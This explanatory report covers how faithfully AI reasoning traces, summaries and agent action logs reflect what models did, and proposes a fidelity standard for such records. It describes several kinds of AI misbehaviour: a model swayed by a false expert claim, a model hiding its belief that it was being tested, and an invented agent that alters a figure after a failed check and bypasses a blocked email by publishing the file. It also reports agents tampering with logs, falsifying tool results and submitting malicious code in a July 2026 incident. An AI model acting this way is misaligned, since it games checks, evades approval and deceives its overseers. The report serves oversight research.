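The worked example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant, built on DeepSeek-14B, gives in to false claims of authority. It draws on an experiment with 398 multiple-choice questions. One version of each question included a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. Asked about a speech by Pope Urban II, for instance, the model correctly connected his discussion of Jerusalem with pilgrimage, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" preferred that answer. GPT-5.4 acted as the monitor and had to identify which answers the false claim had changed.

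| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | Tested, unsupported | 73% of the traces mention the expert, but tests inside the model did not show that the mention reflects how the claim affected the answer |
| Trace to answer | Assumed | The experiment did not edit or shorten traces to see whether the answer would change |
| Trace and answer to monitor | Tested, supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases |

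The university may therefore use the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar questions. It may treat the assistant's answers as based on the stated reasoning only if a later test supports this. It may not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The third link is weaker than it appears in the table. A rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 cases right, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped. A perfect score on 22 cases is also compatible with a true accuracy of about 85%. A useful statement of the result should give the number of cases and the score of the simplest alternative, which Li, Ma and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

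An overseer who has only a summary of the reasoning trace must also assume that the summary is faithful to the trace. She can't test this and has to mark it as an assumption, so any conclusion that depends on it is conditional at best. Suppose the summary of a coding agent's reasoning mentions no doubts about a bug fix. The overseer can conclude that the trace contained no doubts only if the summarizer reliably includes them. To conclude that the model had no doubts, she must also assume that the trace reflects what happened inside the model.

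The provider has both the reasoning trace and the summary, so it could test how faithfully the summary reflects the trace. Without releasing any traces, it could publish how often its summaries omit a hedge or a self-correction. This would address much of the complaint about summaries and give competitors very little to copy.

### Whether a model's hedges track its confidence

Quiz experiments linked people's hedges to how sure they were. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for a similar link in 13 language models' answers to 11 sets of questions.

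To measure a model's confidence in a sentence s, they put the same question to it K more times. Another model then checked how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

confidence(s) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / K

If 2 out of 10 new answers contradict "I think the capital is Canberra", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. Averaging the confidence over every sentence in which the model wrote "I think" gives the confidence that goes with that phrase, for that model and set of questions. The method does not require models to use words as people do. If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, a reader who knew this could still interpret it.

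The habits were fairly stable within one set of questions. When Liu and Cohan used each phrase's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error grew for all 13 models, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The phrases also had similar averages. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean. A reader would therefore learn little from whether a model wrote "probably" or "possibly".

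The order of the phrases held up better. If a model was more confident with one phrase than another on one set of questions, this was usually true on other sets too. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation, was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the agreement fell sharply for most models. These are five of them:

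| Model | Unhedged sentences included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of these models were thus more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. This weakens the argument for deleting hedges because they are unreliable. Replacing "probably" with "possibly" in a summary may do little harm, but removing the word erases the distinction between hedged and unhedged claims, which seems to carry the most information.

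These results concern final answers and may not apply to traces. Liu and Cohan also told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and a model working through a problem has no such instruction. Their measure is limited too, because it counts a model that makes the same mistake every time as fully confident.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model may write "Wait, let me check that again" after it has already settled on an answer, whereas a witness who corrects herself has usually noticed a problem.

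Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested how often models keep writing in this way. They ran nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems and divided each trace into steps. At the end of each step they applied a "logit lens", which converts activations partway through the network into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it and checked whether the trace had stated it yet.

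The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. Detectors for several kinds of mismatch fired about 168,000 times, and 58.0% of these involved steps where the model's commitment had stopped changing but the trace still showed deliberation. In a further test, Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, and the share of correct final answers fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

A trace can also omit corrections that the model made. In about 5% of the detections, the internal signal and the text disagreed for a while and then agreed again, so the model may have made a correction that it never wrote down.

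The match varied greatly with the type of problem. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91% on one set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4% on a set of planning problems. An overseer therefore can't use a single figure to judge how far to trust a particular trace. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so investigators can't use it to find when a model settled on a wrong one, which is often what they want to know.

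Another reason for caution is that a model's recheck may be useful even when it leaves a correct answer unchanged, because it could have caught an error. Li, Yang and colleagues accept that these steps may contribute in ways their method does not detect, although the replacement test suggests that most of the text was not needed for the answer.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues asked whether a trace that ends in the right answer is a valid derivation of it. They used computer-generated arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step.

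One of their problems asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). A valid trace adds the glands to the ilea to get the organs in one manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees. A trace that added the number of manatees to the ilea would get the same result, because there are also 21 manatees. The checking program would rightly reject it. (The problems use a special arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 22, but that doesn't affect the point.)

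Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On similar problems, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, the main model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

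They also trained models on traces from other problems. These models still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly the short ones, but never produced a valid trace.

The models had only 124 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. Still, their result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps written above it are valid, even when nobody trained the model to hide anything.

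It also shows how a summary can make a record more misleading. A summarizer might reduce the faulty manatee trace to "counted the organs in each manatee and multiplied by the number of manatees", which describes the correct method and conceals the wrong step.

### Whether to keep signs that may be unreliable

These studies could be taken to show that a trace loses little information when hedges and self-corrections are removed. If "probably" is a poor guide to a model's confidence, and "wait" often comes after the answer is settled, both may mislead a reader who interprets them as she would if a person had written them. They also make traces longer and harder to follow. On this view, a summary that leaves out empty deliberation could even represent the model's reasoning more accurately than the trace does.

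The opposite conclusion is that overseers need these signs intact because nobody yet knows how reliable they are. None of the three studies tested hedges in the traces of the strongest current models. To find out how reliable those hedges are, researchers would have to collect many traces and compare the doubts in them with outcomes, such as whether the code in question failed. They can't do this if the traces no longer exist or they can see only summaries. Reliability may also change with each new model, so they would have to repeat the work.

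The second argument is stronger for deciding what to keep, because storing a trace costs little and nobody can recover a deleted one. The first is stronger for deciding what to show a busy reader, but it depends on the summarizer being able to tell empty doubts from real ones. A summarizer that works only from the text can't use a logit lens to tell them apart, and may well remove both.

Hedges and corrections can also be useful for what they mention, regardless of what they reveal about confidence. "Maybe the cache hid the failure" gives an engineer a possible cause to test. If a trace reads, "I could delete the log. No, they'd notice," the model may have decided to leave the log alone before it wrote either sentence. An overseer would still want to know that the trace mentions deleting the log and gives the risk of being noticed as the reason not to.

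A reasonable summary would therefore quote the model's doubts about facts and any action it considered and rejected. It could cover routine rechecks in a few words, such as "rechecked the total six times, with the same result". Including the number preserves a possible sign of difficulty.

### Text translated from a model's internal activity

Models do not write all of their reasoning in the trace. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers have therefore begun to translate activations into text, which gives overseers another kind of AI-written record.

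Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one method, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. A researcher records an activation from the model, which is a long list of numbers.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of it in ordinary language.
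3. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from the description.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the original ones.

Training pushes the verbalizer to include information about the activation in its description, because the reconstructor needs that information to reconstruct the activation. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy for people to interpret. In principle, the two copies could learn to use wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

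Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods. This was necessary because nobody can check a description just by looking at the activations, the way Berg could check by playing the recording in *Smith*.

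Hedges in these descriptions need particular care. In the description "the model suspects that this is a test", the word "suspects" comes from the verbalizer. It might reflect some doubt in the original model, or it might just be a natural way to finish the sentence. Someone would have to test this separately, similar to how Liu and Cohan did for answers.

Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. For now, a worrying description is best treated as a reason to investigate. If it suggests that a model believed it was being tested, an evaluator can reread the trace, then rerun the task without anything that might have revealed the test. The person who files the description should keep the activation it came from, note the verbalizer's version, and clearly label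 the description as text that the model under study did not write.

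## Recording what an AI agent did

An overseer who can't be sure how a model reasoned can still check what it did, because an agent's commands leave results such as a changed file or a sent email. A good action log records the time of each step, who acted, which tool they used, the arguments passed to it (such as an email address or an amount of money) and what the tool returned. People rarely read the raw log, and the processing that makes it readable can remove the steps an overseer most needs to see.

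### Ten lines that become five

In this invented log, a company has told an agent to check its March sales report and send it to an outside auditor.

| Line | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the March report | 412 rows |
| 2 | Check the totals | Failed: no match with bank statement |
| 3 | Check the totals | Failed: no match with bank statement |
| 4 | Edit row 207 | Saved |
| 5 | Check the totals | Passed |
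| 6 | Email the report to the auditor | Blocked: outside address needs approval |
| 7 | Email the report to the auditor | Blocked: outside address needs approval |
| 8 | Ask the manager for approval | No reply after 60 seconds |
| 9 | Copy the report to a public folder | Succeeded |
| 10 | Mark the task complete | Succeeded |

Suppose a program removes every failed step. Lines 1, 4, 5, 9 and 10 remain, and the agent seems to have opened the report, corrected a row, checked the totals and shared the file. Each of those lines is accurate, but the reader can't see that the agent changed a figure after the check had failed twice, or that it made the report public after a company rule had stopped the email and nobody had approved it.

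Even in the full log, line 4 doesn't give the old and new values, so a reader can't tell whether the agent fixed a typing error or invented a number that would pass the check.

Few programs delete failures this openly, but ordinary processing can have the same effect. A program first parses the log by splitting the raw text into fields and pairing each action with its result. Errors at this stage are hard to notice because the output looks tidy. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) describe one of their own in *Write Once, Check Many*. Their program paired actions and results by ID number, but most of the runs reused those numbers, so it matched some completed actions with unrelated results. After fixing the error, they counted 79 runs with charges or refunds above $100, up from 64.

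The program may then truncate long results. If it keeps only the beginning of each, it could drop the failure message in line 2, which came at the end of a long printout. Merging repeated events might turn lines 2, 3 and 5 into "Checked the totals (3 times)", which hides the edit between the second check and the third. A model could summarize what is left as "corrected the March report and shared it with the auditor". Finally, a program might attach the label "verified" because the last check passed.

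### Retries and self-corrections

When an agent retries an action, the reader of the log needs to see both the first attempt and what prompted the second, as with a repair in speech. Retrying after a network failure is routine, but retrying after a refusal may be an attempt to work around a rule. The log therefore has to include the error message between the two attempts.

The comparison with speech fails in several ways. Unlike a speaker correcting a word, an agent can't take back an action by trying again. If a payment seems to time out but goes through, the retry pays the bill twice, and a program that deletes the "failed" attempt from the record removes a real payment from it.

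A retry doesn't show that anyone noticed a problem. Software often repeats failed requests automatically, and an agent stuck in a loop may issue the same command dozens of times. The log should record whether the agent or the software around it started each retry.

Finally, the two versions in a spoken repair are usually close together, but an agent may return to a failed step hundreds of lines later with a different tool. In line 9 of the invented log, the agent is in effect retrying line 6, but a program that looks for repeated commands wouldn't connect them.

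### Labels tested against known errors

To check whether labels fit the logs they describe, researchers need to know what happened in each run. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) made this possible by planting errors. Agents built on eight models solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. A whole number might be off by one or two, or have two neighbouring digits swapped. The researchers instructed the agents to use the calculator but didn't tell them it could be wrong. Each model attempted 500 problems twice, and the log recorded both the true result and the one the agent received.

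Simple programs then labelled the runs. One recorded a check if the agent entered the same calculation again in a later step. Another searched the next 30 steps for the false value and the true one to determine which the agent had used.

In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and got the right answer. The labels recorded a recovery but no verification, and a score based on final answers would count the run as an ordinary success, so an overseer could not learn from either that the agent had replaced the calculator's result with its own.

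Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Among errors whose effect the program could trace, it accounted for 10% with Nemotron 3 Ultra, 57% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% with Mistral Large 3. Llama 3.1 70B more often used the calculator's false value, doing so in 63% of such cases, and never repeated a calculation. The shares of silent overrides are approximate because the program detected them partly by the absence of certain phrases. When two people checked a sample, the program had found only 50% to 71% of the overrides they identified.

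An agent does no harm when it overrides a tool's wrong answer to 2 × 3 with the correct one. But if the tool were a pressure gauge or a bank's payment record, an overseer would want to see the original reading, the value the agent used instead, and the label marking the override.

The label for checking was the least reliable. It matched a human reviewer's judgment in 67 of 81 runs, but most runs contained no checking, so a program that always answered "no" would also have done well. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the program had labelled a repeated calculation as checking, sometimes when the agent was stuck in a loop. Two other people labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels, and they agreed with each other no better than the program had agreed with the reviewer. "Verified" may therefore be too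 vague to apply consistently, and "repeated the same calculation" would be a safer label.

Some labels also attributed faults elsewhere to the model. In a second task, about chemistry, gpt-oss-20b appeared to answer only 52% of questions correctly even when its tools worked. On the runs that the server handled correctly, it scored 97%. Most of the apparent failures came from server software that returned the model's tool requests as plain text instead of carrying them out.

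The chemistry task also tested whether agents catch errors in values they can't work out for themselves. They had to look up molecular energies, and the lookup tool sometimes returned a wrong one. The five models tested used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases that the program could decide. Three of them had redone between 41% and 70% of the false calculations in arithmetic, but none redid a false calculation in chemistry. A label such as "checks its tools" that is based on easy problems is therefore poor evidence of how an agent handles harder ones.

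Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with the evidence for it and a note of whether the question applied to that run and whether something cut the run short. Human corrections should appear beside the automatic label without replacing it. The researchers tested only rules they had written, so their error rates don't apply to other labelling software, but the recommendation would suit any such software.

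### Ledgers for questions nobody has asked yet

A label records the answer to a question chosen in advance. After an incident, a company may have a new question, such as whether any agent emailed a person the user had never mentioned. Having a model reread every stored run for each new question is expensive. Nagarajan and colleagues instead had a model read each run once and write a ledger, a factual record of the agent's actions without verdicts. A second model then checked each new rule against the ledger alone.

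One test compared two kinds of ledger on 900 runs from three collections. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions that changed something and a count of operations. The narrative ledger describes every action in order, with its recipients, amounts and outcomes, in about 1,100 tokens of prose. Scripts used the original tool results to determine which rules each run had broken.

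The score is roughly the chance that the reading model rates a run that broke a rule as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The table covers eight rules, such as a ban on deleting files, on 100 runs from SHADE-Arena, a collection in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The reading model was always the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| What the model read | Score |
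|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.882 |
| Full run | 0.881 |
| Structured ledger | 0.865 |
| Full log of tool names and results | 0.839 |
| The same log, with every result shortened | 0.804 |
| The same log, with only the earliest calls | 0.503 |
| Run compressed to a ledger's length | 0.513 |
| Run compressed to four times that length | 0.739 |

The compression software has no information about later questions when it removes words, and it evidently removed many of the details that the rules depended on. The two shortened logs were about equally long, but cutting a little from every result preserved most of the value, while the reader had to guess when everything after a certain point was dropped.

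The narrative ledger did significantly better than the full run on four of eight sets of rules and about as well on the other four. Checking eight rules with the ledger took about a fifth of the tokens needed with the full run, but checking a single rule took more. Part of the ledger's advantage came from the weakness of the model reading the records, since the difference was no longer significant when the same model first listed the relevant actions in the full run. A larger Gemma model reading full runs scored 0.923 on the rules in the table, so an overseer with a strong model and few questions may do better to reread the full run.

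The ledgers also lost details. One structured ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and dropped the amount needed to apply a spending rule. In a check of 611 actions, the recipient, amount or file appeared with its action in 71% of narrative entries but only 30% of structured ones.

Both kinds of ledger did much worse than the full run when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. The narrative ledger also did worse on rules about what a message said. In a set of phone-support runs, customers could change their own settings, and ledgers often recorded these changes without saying who made them. One rule forbade the agent to turn on roaming. In 14 of the runs where the agent followed this rule, the narrative ledger mentioned the customer's own change to roaming without saying who made it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these 14 runs, and none of the other 247 where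 the agent followed the rule.

Even the "full run" was incomplete for the customer-service logs of τ-bench. The original logs store tool calls in a separate field, which the program that converted them to text left out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote its calls into its messages, so the text still included them. For GPT-4o, which produced half of the runs, the text showed the results of calls but not the calls. The comparison between ledgers and full runs is still fair because both started from the same text, but comparisons with programs that read the original logs are not. Anyone who converts a log should check a few runs against the raw files before calling the result complete.

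Nagarajan and colleagues advise organizations to keep the raw runs and have a person read them before any serious decision. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

### The Auditability Card

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out what a log must contain from the conclusion an investigator has to reach. It distinguishes an action that merely appears in the log from one an investigator can reconstruct. If an entry notes a database query but omits its terms and the data it returned, the investigator knows that the agent queried the database but not what it searched for or what it found.

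Some rules can't be checked from a given log. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent emails an outsider, but its log doesn't record approvals. An investigator can't determine from that log whether the agent complied, no matter how many entries it has. She should say so in her report instead of writing that she found no violation.

To expose such gaps in advance, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a set of six questions that the makers of an agent system should answer publicly. Their example answers describe Aegis, a program from their own research group that intercepts tool calls before they run.

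| Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation between agents |
| Which rules can a program check? | Rules with a fixed structure, with each decision stored beside the call |
| How far can an investigator trace responsibility? | To the immediate actor and session, and only partly to whoever delegated the task |
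| What protects the record from changes? | A chain of hashes and a digital signature |
| What happens if logs are missing? | Nothing built in; the investigator needs outside evidence |

In a chain of hashes, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A signature lets an outsider check the chain without trusting the company that runs the system. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is not a good reason to avoid such records.

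The evidence for the proposal comes largely from the group's own tools, and Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system. None of the card's six questions covers derived records, so a company could answer them all well while its overseers read only summaries that omit the failed attempts. The company should also have to explain how it makes any summaries and labels that people use in place of the log.

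### The records of the July 2026 incident

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to reconstruct events from very large logs. Wijk and colleagues had two main records. The first was a copy of 1.2 million entries from an unauthorized message board where about 1,200 agents had communicated. Most entries were fragments of files, and together they made up just over 70,000 messages and files. The second was the agents' transcripts, which contained their actions and raw reasoning.

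OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the set covered only about 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and, the investigators believe, the right agent for six more. This test was possible only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

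The transcripts still had gaps. They did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. When a container (the enclosed environment an agent worked in) reset, recent activity was lost from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending messages it had written.

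GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It went through all the transcripts twelve times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each relevant entry, it wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches.

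They found several kinds of error in this work:

- One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results. A later search aimed at them found 96 affected transcripts but still missed some.
- A database of messages built from the transcripts contained about 110,000, far more than the board itself, probably in large part because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.
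- A model that sorted messages by purpose couldn't reliably tell tampering with transcripts from tricking the scoring system. The investigators merged the two categories, which was sensible because a broad label that fits is better than a precise one that may not.

The summaries could also be too favorable to the agents. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also did the analysis. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Having a second model from another developer read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

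Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which was the target, ran AI analysis agents over its own log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to work out what had happened. That log is valuable because it doesn't depend on what the developer chose to capture or share, although an AI did much of the reading here too.

### Choices for whoever designs a log

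The first decision is how much of each tool's output to keep. In the computer-use runs that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, file contents and command outputs made up most of the log and contained the evidence missing from the ledgers. This is a reason to keep the full output in the source record, with access restricted because it may include passwords and personal data. A shorter copy for everyday reading should trim each result instead of dropping the later ones, and mark each cut with the amount removed and a link to the full text.

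A designer must also decide how far to rely on the agent's own account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its session. This is partly unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a claim such as "the bug is fixed" is hard to confirm from a log of actions.

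*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. The agent had run the test, but the result did not support the broader claim. An accurate report would have described the mock test and listed a test with the real program as still to do.

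An agent's account is useful for explaining why it acted, but a separate system should record what it did. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents edited log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the investigators' transcripts, which came from a different mechanism. Falsified tool results did get into the transcripts, because agents had taken control of software that handled their commands. The recorder therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, and for important actions the receiving system should keep its own record too. For example, investigators can check an agent's log against a bank's list of payments.

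A log can use fixed fields, free text or both. Fixed fields make it easy to search, and an empty field can reveal a gap. But they leave out whatever the designer did not foresee, and a model filling them in may record ten purchases as one. Free text can describe unexpected events, but its writer may forget to say who acted. A log that combines them can have fixed fields for the actor, action, arguments, result, approval and any earlier attempt, with room for a free-text note. The fields also need enough possible values. If the approval field for line 9 of the invented log could hold only "yes" or nothing, a blank might mean that the manager refused, she never replied or the agent never asked.

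## A fidelity standard and how to test a record against it

Transcripts, summaries, reasoning traces and action logs tend to lose the same kinds of information, so one standard can cover them all. This report assembles the nine requirements below from court-reporting rules, evidence law and experiments on transcription, rewriting and agent logs. No court or standards body has issued them as a set, and nobody has tested whether people who follow all nine make better decisions.

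### The nine requirements

1. The keeper preserves the source record unaltered for as long as anyone may rely on something made from it, and every derived record links back to it.
2. The derived record omits nothing whose absence could change its meaning for the intended use, and it lists the kinds of material left out.
3. Hedges, attributions, exceptions and disagreements stay attached to the claims they qualify. If a decision may depend on a hedged claim, the record quotes it.
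4. Where a correction matters, the record keeps the first version, the correction and whatever prompted it. This covers an agent's failed attempts as well as a speaker's words.
5. The record marks known gaps, such as inaudible speech or missing log entries, and any words that come from the recorder, such as guesses, notes and labels.
6. Every claim in a summary links to the exact passage that supports it.
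7. The record includes an account of how people and software made it, with versions, settings, prompts and human edits.
8. Someone has tested the method on similar material, and the record gives the result with its margin of error.
9. A named person answers for the record and states what they compared with the source.

The ban on material omissions has the same weakness as the federal meaning test for court transcripts. Both require an editor to guess what will matter later, so the source has to stay available.

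A tester has to compare a record with the original source, which is easy to confuse with a later version. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated clinic visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and the other carried 12. In one visit, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A tester who compared the notes with the interpreter's English, rather than with the patient's own words, would have called them faithful.

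A record that keeps a statement but omits its correction can be worse than one that omits both. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, none with real patients. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint called a spica and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded the spica as treatment given.

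The same audit shows why records should mark gaps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one product recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Writing "inaudible" would have been safer in both cases.

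*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) shows what a usable tool for checking links to source passages might look like. The prototype lists the facts in a deposition with page and line numbers, then shows which ones a summary covers fully, partly or not at all. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The linked passage supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the link as insufficient. The paper demonstrates the prototype but does not test whether it helps lawyers catch more errors.

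### Three grades of use

Few records justify the effort of meeting all nine requirements in full. In *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the Federation of American Scientists asks whether AI-drafted police reports are reliable enough for their intended purpose. Asking the same question about any record is a good way to decide how much checking it needs.

| Use | What the reader does | What the record needs |
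|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Finds passages, then opens the source | Links, a stated method, and a test of how many known passages a search finds |
| Routine review | Acts on the record in ordinary cases and opens the source when something looks odd | All nine requirements, with a test of the method and a few random checks in each batch |
| Evidence for a contested decision | Relies on the record to settle something that people dispute | All nine, with a person checking every passage that bears on the decision, and access to the source for those affected |

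A record's grade depends on how it is used, so the grade can change even if the text doesn't. A rough transcript is a search aid when an investigator uses it to find the right ten minutes of audio. If she pastes a sentence from it into a dismissal letter, she is using it as evidence and should first do the extra checks that evidence requires.

A record whose source no longer exists can't reach the top grade, however carefully written it seems. Neither can a provider's reasoning summary while the provider withholds the trace. An overseer may still have to use such records, but she should look for other evidence before deciding anything important.

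### Choosing and comparing passages

A test of the method starts with passages from real records. For speech, a passage might be one question and its answer. For an agent log, it might be one action with its result and any retry.

1. The tester searches the source records for hedges, negations, corrections, questions and admissions. In agent logs, she adds refusals, retries and approvals.
2. She draws a random sample from these passages and a second random sample from everything else.
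3. If the source is audio, someone who has not seen the derived record writes out each sampled passage in full.
4. Two raters, working separately, see the source text and the derived text in the same plain type, labelled A and B in random order. They note every difference in meaning.
5. The tester then reveals which text is which and classifies the differences.

The search has to run on the source, because searching the record can't find a "maybe" that was left out of it. With audio, this means listening to random stretches or searching the output of more than one speech recognizer. The two samples also need separate failure rates, because passages full of hedges and corrections will probably fail more often than the rest and would exaggerate how much of the whole record is wrong.

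*Evaluation-as-Search (2026)*, a study of AI meeting assistants, found other errors to check for in a record. The assistants presented tentative discussions as decisions, credited remarks to the wrong person and reversed the order in which people spoke. They also invented exact counts, such as "all three constraints" when the meeting had mentioned two.

Hiding which text is which keeps raters from excusing faults in the human version or looking harder for them in the machine's. This works well for transcripts but badly for summaries, because raters can usually tell that the shorter text is the summary. When testing summaries, the tester can mix in some written by people and hide who wrote each one.

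A human-written summary can contain errors, so using one as the answer key to save time is risky. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some notes stated a tentative judgment as fact. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

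Raters should score changes in meaning separately from word errors, because the two often diverge. These examples are invented.

| Source | Derived record | Word errors | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um, the, the van was, uh, white." | "The van was white." | 3 | None |
| "I didn't see the gate open." | "I did see the gate open." | 1 | Reversed |
| "Did I lock it?" | "I did lock it." | 2 | A question becomes a statement |
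| "It was three, no, two o'clock." | "It was two o'clock." | 2 | The first answer disappears |

The harmless change has the most word errors. For changes in certainty, the score sheet should also show whether certainty went up or down. Belem and colleagues found that language models summarizing academic abstracts raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, though the study's measure for whole documents still needs independent validation.

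Another column can show how serious each change is. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) had doctors rate the severity of errors by seven AI scribes and combined the ratings into one score per product. Such a score helps a buyer compare products, but someone relying on a particular record also needs the list of individual changes, because the score doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

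### What 100 passages can show

Suppose the raters find a change in meaning in 6 of 100 randomly chosen passages. The best estimate of the failure rate is 6%, but another 100 passages might contain 3 failures or 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. If the true rate were 2.2%, a sample of 100 would contain six or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12.6%, six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

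Finding no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent passages all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 4.8%. A clean result from 100 passages is therefore still compatible with a rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough passages that a method with a 1% failure rate would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

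0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

For a method with a true failure rate of 1% to pass no more than 5% of the time, a tester needs to check 299 passages and find no failures. If she wants to allow one failure, she needs 473. She must choose the sample size before she starts. If she plans for 299, finds one failure and then extends the sample to 473, that method will pass about 7.6% of the time.

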